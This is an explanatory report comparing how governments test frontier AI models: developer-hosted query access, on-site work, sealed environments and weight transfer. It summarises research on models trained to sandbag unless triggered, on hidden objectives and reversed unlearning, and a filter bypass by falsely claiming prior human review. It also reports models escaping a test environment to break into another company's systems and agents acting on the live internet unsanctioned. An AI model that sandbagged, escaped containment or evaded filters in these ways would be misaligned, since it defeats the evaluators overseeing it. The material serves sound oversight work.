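# Where governments test frontier AI models: developer-hosted and government-held arrangements compared

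## What a government test of a frontier model involves and where each part can sit

In a government test of a frontier AI model, public officials measure what one of the most capable AI systems can do and how well its protections work, often before the developer releases it. Britain and the United States mostly arrange these tests by voluntary agreement with developers, while the European Union can also rely on a law. Officials may send questions over the internet to a model on the company's servers, run their own copy in a government facility, or use an arrangement in between. The location largely determines which side can see the other's secrets and how thoroughly anyone can examine the model.

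### What officials test, and why before release

A frontier model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 is a very large neural network. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of data, which produces a set of learned numbers called weights. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough specialised chips can run or alter the model without asking the developer. Ordinary users have only query access. They send inputs to the model over a connection (an API) and read its outputs, while the weights stay on the company's machines.

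Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A model with these safeguards may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but still contain the knowledge. Testers therefore measure both what the model can do and how easily someone can get past its safeguards. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with US government evaluators, tests both. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. On capability, the models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. On safeguards, the models went on to answer most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially harmful.

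Many tests concern agents, which are models connected to tools. Software carries out the commands in the model's replies and returns the results to it, so the model can work through many steps of a task with no person involved.

Hacking was the main risk that drew Washington's attention to pre-release testing. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic held back the release and gave a preview to 150 key players in cyber defence so that they could start patching. The case for early testing is similar, since a warning is more useful while few people can use the model.

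With biological and chemical weapons, the concern is "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person could already manage. For loss of control, evaluators ask whether a system can carry out long sequences of actions by itself in ways that might limit human oversight. Governments can bring their own secret knowledge of real threats to these tests. But in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute judged the science too young to give confident assurances that a system is safe.

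### The testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its evaluation team in November 2023. Its evaluators have looked at chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and effects on society.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which other agencies contribute expertise and join in tests. The taskforce started in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. It had more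 than 10 member agencies as of May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2026, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By late October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about its tests uses the older name, CAISI. According to NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

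The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, is responsible for classified testing of models' hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out any mandatory licence. However, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He identified neither the models nor his sources, so outsiders cannot easily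 check how far practice differs from the order.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It is the only one of the four bodies that works from a statute that binds developers.

### One test in five parts

A test has five parts: the weights, the machines that run them, the agent environment in which the model acts, the test items, and the results. A capture-the-flag exercise, which the AI Security Institute uses extensively, shows how these parts work together.

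Suppose UK AISI wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a poorly defended server. Its engineers build a small network of virtual computers and hide a line of text, the flag, on one of them. This network, together with the machine and hacking tools that the model will use, is the agent environment. The test items are the written instructions, the flag and the scoring rules, which may give partial credit. The developer has loaded the model's weights onto its own servers, which run the model.

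The test then runs in a loop. UK AISI's software sends the instructions to the developer's servers, and the model replies with a command, such as one to scan the target for open connections. The software runs that command in the agent environment and sends the output back, and the model replies with another command. A hard task can take many turns. If a reply contains the flag, the software records a success. The test produces transcripts, scores and a report that the evaluators write from them.

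In this version, the weights and the machines that run them are on the developer's side and the other parts start on the government's, but any of them could move. The developer could copy the weights to a government data centre, or encrypt them and put them on a third company's machines. UK AISI could use an agent environment the developer has already built, which would save work but let the developer watch each step. If the target is a copy of a classified military network, the environment almost certainly has to stay with the government. Test items can also come from an outside firm, as DualChem did.

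Control of the results is separate from control of the machines. Under the June order, the NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might supply a model and never learn its score. Officials can also withhold results from the public. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd responded to press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and asked that publication continue where possible. If there was such an instruction, it was not absolute, because NIST later listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after those reports with weights that anyone can download.

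### Four arrangements along a range

A test is developer-hosted when the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and government-held when a government body has its own copy on machines it controls. These are the ends of a range, and four arrangements cover most of it.

In the simplest arrangement, government staff query the model on the developer's servers from their own offices. In an on-site evaluation, they work on the developer's premises and use the developer's machines. The weights stay on the developer's servers in both cases.

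The third arrangement is a sealed environment that neither side fully controls. The two main forms are secure enclaves and remote research environments. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed to stop the machine's owner from reading its contents. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed report showing which software is running inside. A remote research environment is a controlled workspace where outsiders run approved code on material they cannot copy out.

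The last is weight transfer, in which the developer gives a government facility a copy of the weights.

The typical position of each part looks like this, though the terms of a particular agreement can change any cell.

| Part | Query access | On-site evaluation | Sealed environment | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer | Inside the seal | Government has a copy |
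| Machines that run them | Developer | Developer | Either side or a third party, with limits on what the owner can see or the user can remove | Government |
| Agent environment | Usually government | Usually developer | Inside the seal or connected to it | Government |
| Test items | Government, but prompts reach the developer's machines | Government staff bring them in | Inside the seal | Government |
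| Results | Both sides can record the exchanges | Government, subject to rules on what may leave the building | Only agreed outputs leave | Government |

Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement a government is using. In May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, but it did not specify whether the weights go there. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that his agency wants access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean a service that the company controls or a version inside a government environment. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August is the document most likely to settle the question for the United States, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing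 AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on September 10.

### Security, independence and depth

Three measures serve to compare the arrangements.

Security means preventing theft of the weights, exposure of the test items, and damage by the model during testing. A capture-the-flag exercise, for example, gives hacking tools to a model that may be good at using them, so the agent environment has to contain it.

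Independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose the tests, run them and report the findings without influence from a party with a stake in the outcome. That party is usually the developer, which may control the servers, the staff who help with the set-up and which version of the model is provided. It can also be another arm of government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes an arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and rules on which models meet it, with no outside check. Moving the weights to another building would not change that, so location determines only part of an evaluator's independence.

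Depth is how much the tester can learn from a test. It depends on how much of the model the tester can see, how much they can change (for instance, by switching off safeguards), and how long they have. The AI Security Institute has described light automated testing as taking one to two weeks from start to finished report, while its deepest assessments, in which human experts attack the model, can take several weeks. If the window is at most 30 days, an arrangement that needs ten days of set-up leaves at most 20 for testing, which makes the test considerably less deep.

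### What each side wants to keep secret

Developers guard their weights most closely, because anyone who steals them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. They also want to protect their methods. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies joining the American scheme may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests, and that sensitive model details concentrated in federal systems could become a target. The June order addresses some of these concerns by making access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections.

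The government keeps its test items secret for two reasons. First, once questions circulate, they can end up in training data, and a later model may score well because it has already seen them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments therefore need their own tests that models have never seen. Second, the items can themselves be dangerous. A realistic test of whether a model can help build a weapon has to follow a realistic route to building it, and an adversary who saw a classified benchmark would learn which abilities American officials fear. Secrecy has a drawback for developers, though. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a US technology policy group, objected in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense that the NSA labels models through a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

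The developer's weights and the government's test questions are both secret, but both have to be in the memory of the same machines while a test runs. On an ordinary computer, the operator can read that memory, so a developer that operates the machines can read the questions, and a government that operates them can copy the weights.

The AI Security Institute has suggested non-logging guarantees, under which a developer promises not to record what evaluators send. These offer some protection, but an evaluator working over an API cannot directly confirm that the developer has complied. That may be acceptable for questions that are confidential but unclassified, but not for classified ones, because US officials may not put classified material on a computer that the government has not approved for it. In the most sensitive US tests, the model therefore has to run on approved computers, and a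 developer that has none must either build them or let a copy of the model's weights leave its premises.

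## How much of the model the tester can see and change

One argument for putting the weights on a government computer is that a deep test requires it. Judging that argument requires knowing what testers can do at each level of access and what they have found in experiments with the extra access.

### From sampled text to edited weights

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers called activations and passes them through many layers, each of which uses its weights to compute new activations. The last layer gives every possible next token a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the software also computes gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the model's error, and uses them to adjust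 the weights and reduce that error.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of the model a tester can see and change. With black-box access, the tester writes inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives the tester full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and lets them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

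Black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the model's raw reasoning traces (the working it writes before an answer), snapshots from earlier in training, a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse, and the option to switch off the filters on inputs and outputs. A tester can therefore measure a model without its safeguards and without seeing any of its internal numbers. Reasoning traces help the tester tell whether a model could not do a task or declined to try.

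Access to token probabilities mainly saves testers effort and reduces noise. If a model gives the correct answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question 5% of the time, a tester who asks 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer, while a tester who can read the probabilities sees the 5% at once. The gain is smaller when the model reasons at length before answering, because the answer's probability then depends on that reasoning.

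A tester who can read a model's activations can train a probe, which is a small classifier that recognises a pattern in them, such as the one that appears when the model follows an instruction to be dishonest. A tester with access to gradients can use software to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards by calculating which change would help most, instead of by trial and error. A tester who can change the weights can remove parts of the network, add noise to it or retrain it.

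Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box, but Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own examples as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for cases where the tester can also rewrite the loss function, the formula that defines an error during training. The difference matters because fine-tuning on a tester's own examples has a better experimental record than methods that only read a model's internals.

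### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues rate model access, information and time on separate scales. The information scale covers the training data, the deployment set-up, the company's own test results and its safety measures, and a company's disclosure about each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For training data, a minimal disclosure lists the sources the company excluded and the dual-use topics it kept. A comprehensive one breaks down the whole dataset, explains the filtering and lets evaluators run controlled searches. The time scale runs from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

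They then combined the scales into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more concrete. Developers that sign the Code agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not specify what each would involve.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
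| Model access | Black-box, with reasoning traces, helpful-only versions and filters off | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, token probabilities, control of sampling and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom loss functions and the filters themselves |
| Information | Mostly minimal, with more on safety measures | Adds deployment settings and detailed accounts of the company's test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports |
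| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or when release depends on the result |

The match with the Code is the authors' own interpretation, and practice has often fallen short of even AL1. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Governments have reached parts of AL2 when testing safeguards, though. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with filter scores, design details and known weaknesses. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The American window of up to 30 days contains about 21 working days, so it would meet the Code's figure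 only if testers started almost immediately.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find by prompting, even for a tester who has the full training data and specification. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so a developer that opened its model's activations to testers for three days would be giving them less than it seemed.

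### The case for going deeper

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. They argued that white-box methods find failures more efficiently and can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics can do no more than collect examples if limited to prompting. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, the tester would have a much better reason to think that the model treats them alike.

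"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also calls for "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, data and the company's own findings, partly because this material shows testers where to look. The paper concludes that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditors had. A report of no problems means much less after a week of prompting than after a month of retraining the model.

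In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor of algorithms replied that an audit should decide whether a system is harming people and leave the cause to the engineers who fix it. The auditor works from historical records of how a system treated people, which requires no view of its insides. This seems right for a hiring or health-care algorithm already in use. But an unreleased frontier model has no such record, and governments want to prevent the worst harms from happening even once.

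*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, and that the results of black-box tests faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is an advantage over examining the model's internals, which someone still has to interpret. But this holds only for the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

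Experiments can help to settle the dispute. Researchers build models with known secrets and then check what testers find at different depths.

### What fine-tuning brings out

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods of "unlearning" to a small version of Meta's Llama 3. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. This gave them 65 versions, including one model from earlier work. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks through prompts and six that tampered with activations or weights.

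The two kinds of attack can give very different results, as they did with representation rerouting, one of the eight methods. The original model answered 70% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. After unlearning, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box tester would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

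The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI staff on the team also ran a proprietary prompt attack that their co-authors outside the institute could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples recovered more than 30 percentage points from every unlearning method that had left the model usable. So little training is unlikely to teach a model much biology, which suggests that the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

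How a government should interpret fine-tuning results depends on who will be able to alter the model. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, fine-tuning directly measures what an attacker could get. If the weights stay secret and users can only send prompts, fine-tuning gives a cautious upper estimate that users may never reach. The results can still improve forecasts of prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues predicted how successful the worst-case prompt attack would be, adding tampering results raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest but useful gain.

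All of these models came from one family with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier system. The group also tested nine models for resistance to harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but the sample was too small to show a reliable correlation between the two. In a broader study, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely fail.

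### Ten ways to catch a model that underperforms

A model that deliberately does worse on a test than it could is "sandbagging". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project led from UK AISI, set up a contest to find out whether testers could catch it. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to draw suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

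In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers, but the team wrote that it was the only model that should be deployed. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. The blue team was also 95% confident that Yew, an honest model, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the weak model that the team was using as its trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing.

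In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it judged two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single solved example raised its scores sharply, which increased the team's confidence that it was dishonest from 25% to 96%. The same technique helped the team correctly identify Maple as honest.

Training access made the team's judgement of Oak less accurate. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the team did not have time to train on those. Training on other tasks did not improve Oak's hacking, so the team's confidence that it was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%, and they failed to flag it. Later analysis found that training on one solved hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. That would have revealed the sandbagging but overstated its extent, since sandbagging had lowered Oak's score by only 13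 points.

Taylor and colleagues compared ten methods in all. They tried those with an asterisk only after they knew the answers.

| Method | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Missed Cedar and flagged harmless quirks |
| Prompting for better scores | Outputs | Unreliable, since honest models improved too |
| Having the model write the user's side | Outputs | Unreliable |
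| Probes for deception | Activations | Right about Cedar, but double negatives set them off |
| Probes for sandbagging* | Activations | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights* | Weights | Some gains, but honest behaviour could produce them too |
| Sorting activations into labelled features* | Activations | Some suspicious features, but a risk of false alarms |
| Training on one solved example of the test task | Fine-tuning | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, with some false alarms |
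| Training on a different task | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No improvement |

Fine-tuning caused false alarms because it also improved honest models. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the blue team kept accusing it of hiding its ability. These false alarms may matter less to a government official who wants to know what a model can do, since the official needs the score after training whether or not the model was hiding anything before. They matter when the official wants to know whether a model is deceptive or a developer has rigged it.

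The contest's rules favoured white-box detectors, because the red team could train its models against black-box detectors but not white-box ones. The models were also trained to sandbag automatically, so their reasoning contained no plan to detect. A model that used reasoning to decide to underperform might be easier to catch, or harder if it learned to resist retraining. In an earlier practice round with two clumsier sandbaggers, the testers identified one from transcripts alone and accused no honest model.

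### Where reading the internals did not help

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from white-box tools. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden habits, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to disclose it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

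With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and reached 51.6% to 58.0%. Each used a helper model to write many varied inputs, such as raw text for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format. The white-box tools did worse than these three. One of them, which adjusted the activations to make models more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator followed the false leads. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

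Access to the model's internals did sometimes help. One model had a bias against AI regulation, and the investigator found it through chat in only 1 of 16 runs. A tool that sorts activations into labelled features raised that to 8 by leading the investigator to ask about policy, though a black-box tool, which doesn't use the internals, raised it to 15.

This does not conflict with the fine-tuning results, because AuditBench's white-box tools read or adjusted activations and never retrained the model. The investigator was also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a similar exercise, three of four human teams found the concealed objective in a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

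The best tools in AuditBench count as "black-box", but they require the tester to control the raw text that enters the model or to write the opening words of its reply. A standard chat interface may allow neither, in which case the developer would have to give the tester more access.

### Does deep testing require holding the weights?

The argument that a government needs a model's weights to test it thoroughly depends on three claims: that methods that inspect or change the model's internals find dangers that prompting misses, that only someone who holds the weights can run those methods, and that a government that received the weights would be capable of using them.

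The evidence for the first of these is good for fine-tuning but mixed for reading activations. This weakens the overall argument, because fine-tuning on the tester's own examples falls under AL2 and developers can offer it through an interface. OpenAI sold such a service for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

Casper and colleagues listed the main testing techniques and the access each one needs. Only one item on the list, copying the weights, required unrestricted access, and it is not a test. Every technique that works on the model itself, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, is possible with what they called "de facto white-box" access, where testers can run any process they like on a model but cannot take its weights away. The remaining techniques need the developer's data, code or documents, which a copy of the weights does not include.

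*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working service that lets researchers inspect and change very large open models held on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, and the software turns it into a list of operations and sends it to the server. The server inserts those operations between the steps of the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one demonstration, setting three neurons to a high value made a model complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". The service also handles gradients, changes to weights and training loops.

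However, it does not show that a developer could safely offer this on a closed model. The service hosts models whose weights anyone can download, so it does not need to keep them secret. On a closed model, some requests would reveal information the developer wants to protect. Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of weights and activations could let a tester reconstruct the weights, and Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. A developer would therefore want to refuse some requests, which would give it some control over the tests. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes. They also describe a proposal in which auditors build their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

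A government might not be able to use the weights even if it had them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of AI models, all using models with downloadable weights. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied weak models even after much better ones had become available. They attribute this partly to engineering. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips just to load, and researchers then have to adapt their experiments to a system spread across many machines. Developers may also spend weeks or months working out how to fine-tune a model. UK AISI's blue team ran out of time even though it had the weights of all five models and the skill to train them.

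Working at the developer's offices does not guarantee deep access to the model either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices that summer. They were investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved.

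The claim is therefore wrong about what is technically possible, though part of it can be defended on grounds of trust. A tester who asks a developer's server for activations, or for a fine-tuned copy, cannot easily check that what the server returns is genuine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much they rely on the company's word. The highest grade would rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper concludes that neither this grade nor the one below it is feasible yet. A government with its own copy at least knows that every test ran on the same file, though it still has to establish that this file is the model the developer will release.

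The most effective technique in UK AISI's contest needs a solved example of the test task. Using it on a developer's machines would also weaken secrecy, because the tester would have to hand over the answer as well as the question. For a classified weapons test, that is worse than exposing the question alone.

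## Querying the model on the developer's servers

Most government tests that officials and companies have publicly described use query access. Neither side has to build anything, so a team with existing tests can start almost as soon as the developer opens an account for it.

### From the access key to the score

The developer first issues an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the tester with every request. The key's settings determine which models the tester can reach, which filters apply and how much traffic the servers accept. A government account can therefore reach a model that customers cannot use. The developer can cancel the key at any time.

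The two sides then agree on which versions of the model to test. According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. A tester usually wants at least two versions, one without safeguards and the one planned for release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a series of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, which let testers develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones.

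Filters are separate from the model, so a developer can switch them off for one account. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so removing its effect takes a different version of the model, which the developer has to keep or make.

The developer also sets rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account can send per minute. Charnock and colleagues note that a commercial account's limits can stop an evaluator from collecting enough results to be statistically significant, so a government tester generally needs higher limits.

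To test agents, a government runs its own agent environment, and its software calls the developer's model from there. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise in which the institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. The agents worked inside virtual machines in the institute's research environment, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten runs, they took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

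Developers have since asked for more say over the government's half of the set-up. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under conditions set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the agent environment should have no internet access and connect only to the model's API. The API key should stay outside the environment, where the model cannot take it. Evaluators should also check that the challenge is solvable, state in every prompt what is out of bounds, and monitor each run live. OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

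The government does the scoring. A common measure is *pass@k*, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five, so pass@5 can make it look far more capable than its average success rate does. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates as the main statistic in UK AISI's pre-release tests, but warns that they do not show how a model succeeded and that software bugs can distort them. Evaluators therefore also need to read transcripts, which they have with query access because their own software records both sides of the exchange.

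### What UK AISI and CAISI have received

The fullest accounts are Anthropic's post and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, published on the same day in September 2025. Both describe tests of safeguards in which government testers had much more access than an ordinary customer has.

| | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Helpful-only variants and custom configurations based on earlier results | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
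| Filters | Unreleased prototypes, with the option to switch parts off | Several early versions, then the latest ones |
| View inside the filters | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | The filters' scores, in real time |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse and details of the safeguards' design | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities and specific prohibited requests |
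| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact in critical phases |

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts for misuse, which would otherwise have locked the testers out.

Testers develop attacks much faster when they can see the filters' scores. They can change a few words of a request, see whether the score falls, and continue in whichever direction works, whereas an outsider learns only that something blocked the request. Government testers found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed a text could get it past Anthropic's early filters. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. UK AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

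Nearly all of this detail comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work favourably. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and safeguard details, but it and NIST both refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Access has also varied between developers. In alignment tests in late 2025, UK AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5.

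### How long testers have had

UK AISI's safeguard work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again.

Tests tied to a single release have been much shorter. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and UK AISI had less than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack the time to design new methods, build software for a particular model or repeat failed tests. A week may be enough to run existing tests on a new model and compare its scores with the last one's, but it is unlikely to be enough if the new model can do something that nobody has written a test for.

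Public information for 2026 is clearer about whether a government had access than about how long the access lasted. The American order allows up to 30 days. NIST gave a count of CAISI's evaluations in May but no durations, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 lists cyber evaluations by both CAISI and UK AISI.

Where testing is voluntary, a developer that lets a government test one model can refuse access to the next. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. Only selected US organisations could use the new model at the time, and neither Anthropic nor UK AISI disclosed whether the UK would get access later.

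### The developer can read the questions

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the developer, but the servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. In agent tests, the evaluator's software typically sends the whole transcript so far with each new turn, so the developer's servers receive the instructions, every command, the layout of the simulated network and, if the model succeeds, the flag. The government can keep the scoring rules to itself unless the evaluator uses the same developer's model to grade the answers.

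A developer that kept this material could train on it. It could also adjust its filters to block those particular prompts, which would improve the score without making users much safer. Either could happen without bad intent, because companies routinely collect examples of dangerous requests to improve their filters, and a government's test prompts look like very good examples.

The developer can promise not to log the evaluator's queries, but the evaluator cannot verify this over an API. In the EU, the AI Office has the legal power to have logging disabled. Turning off all logging, however, would conflict with the audit trails that Charnock and colleagues recommend, which record who connected and what they did. Such records are a sensible precaution when the developer has given outsiders a model that will help with a cyberattack. A workable compromise might be for the developer to record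 the account, the time and the volume of traffic while the evaluator keeps the contents. This is compatible with Anthropic's conditions for cyber tests, which make the evaluator responsible for live monitoring.

Governments can also rotate the tests and treat every question as compromised once it has been sent to a developer. Rotation works even if the developer breaks its promise, and it can reveal a leak. If a new model scores 80% on old questions and 60% on new ones of equal difficulty, it was probably trained on the old ones.

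A set the size of DualChem, which has 600 questions, would last for only six tests if each test used 100 new ones, and CAISI has already run far more tests than that. Results would also be less precise with 100 questions than with all 600. For a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way instead of 4.

Large agent tasks are even harder to replace. One of UK AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, and designing another like it presumably takes a long time. It is easy to make variants by changing the machine names, addresses and flags, but a model that has learned the route through the network would still have an advantage. For weapons questions, there may be only a few realistic routes to a weapon to ask about.

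Logging matters least when officials are testing safeguards in order to get them fixed, since they hand their successful attacks to the developer anyway.

### The tested model may not be the released one

A tester with query access knows the model's name and sees its answers, but cannot inspect the file that produced them. A developer could in principle give officials a weaker model than the one it plans to sell, though ordinary engineering changes are a more likely cause of a mismatch. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a 20-business-day test that the tested version is too different from the released one. Testing later makes the result more likely to apply to the product but leaves less time to fix problems.

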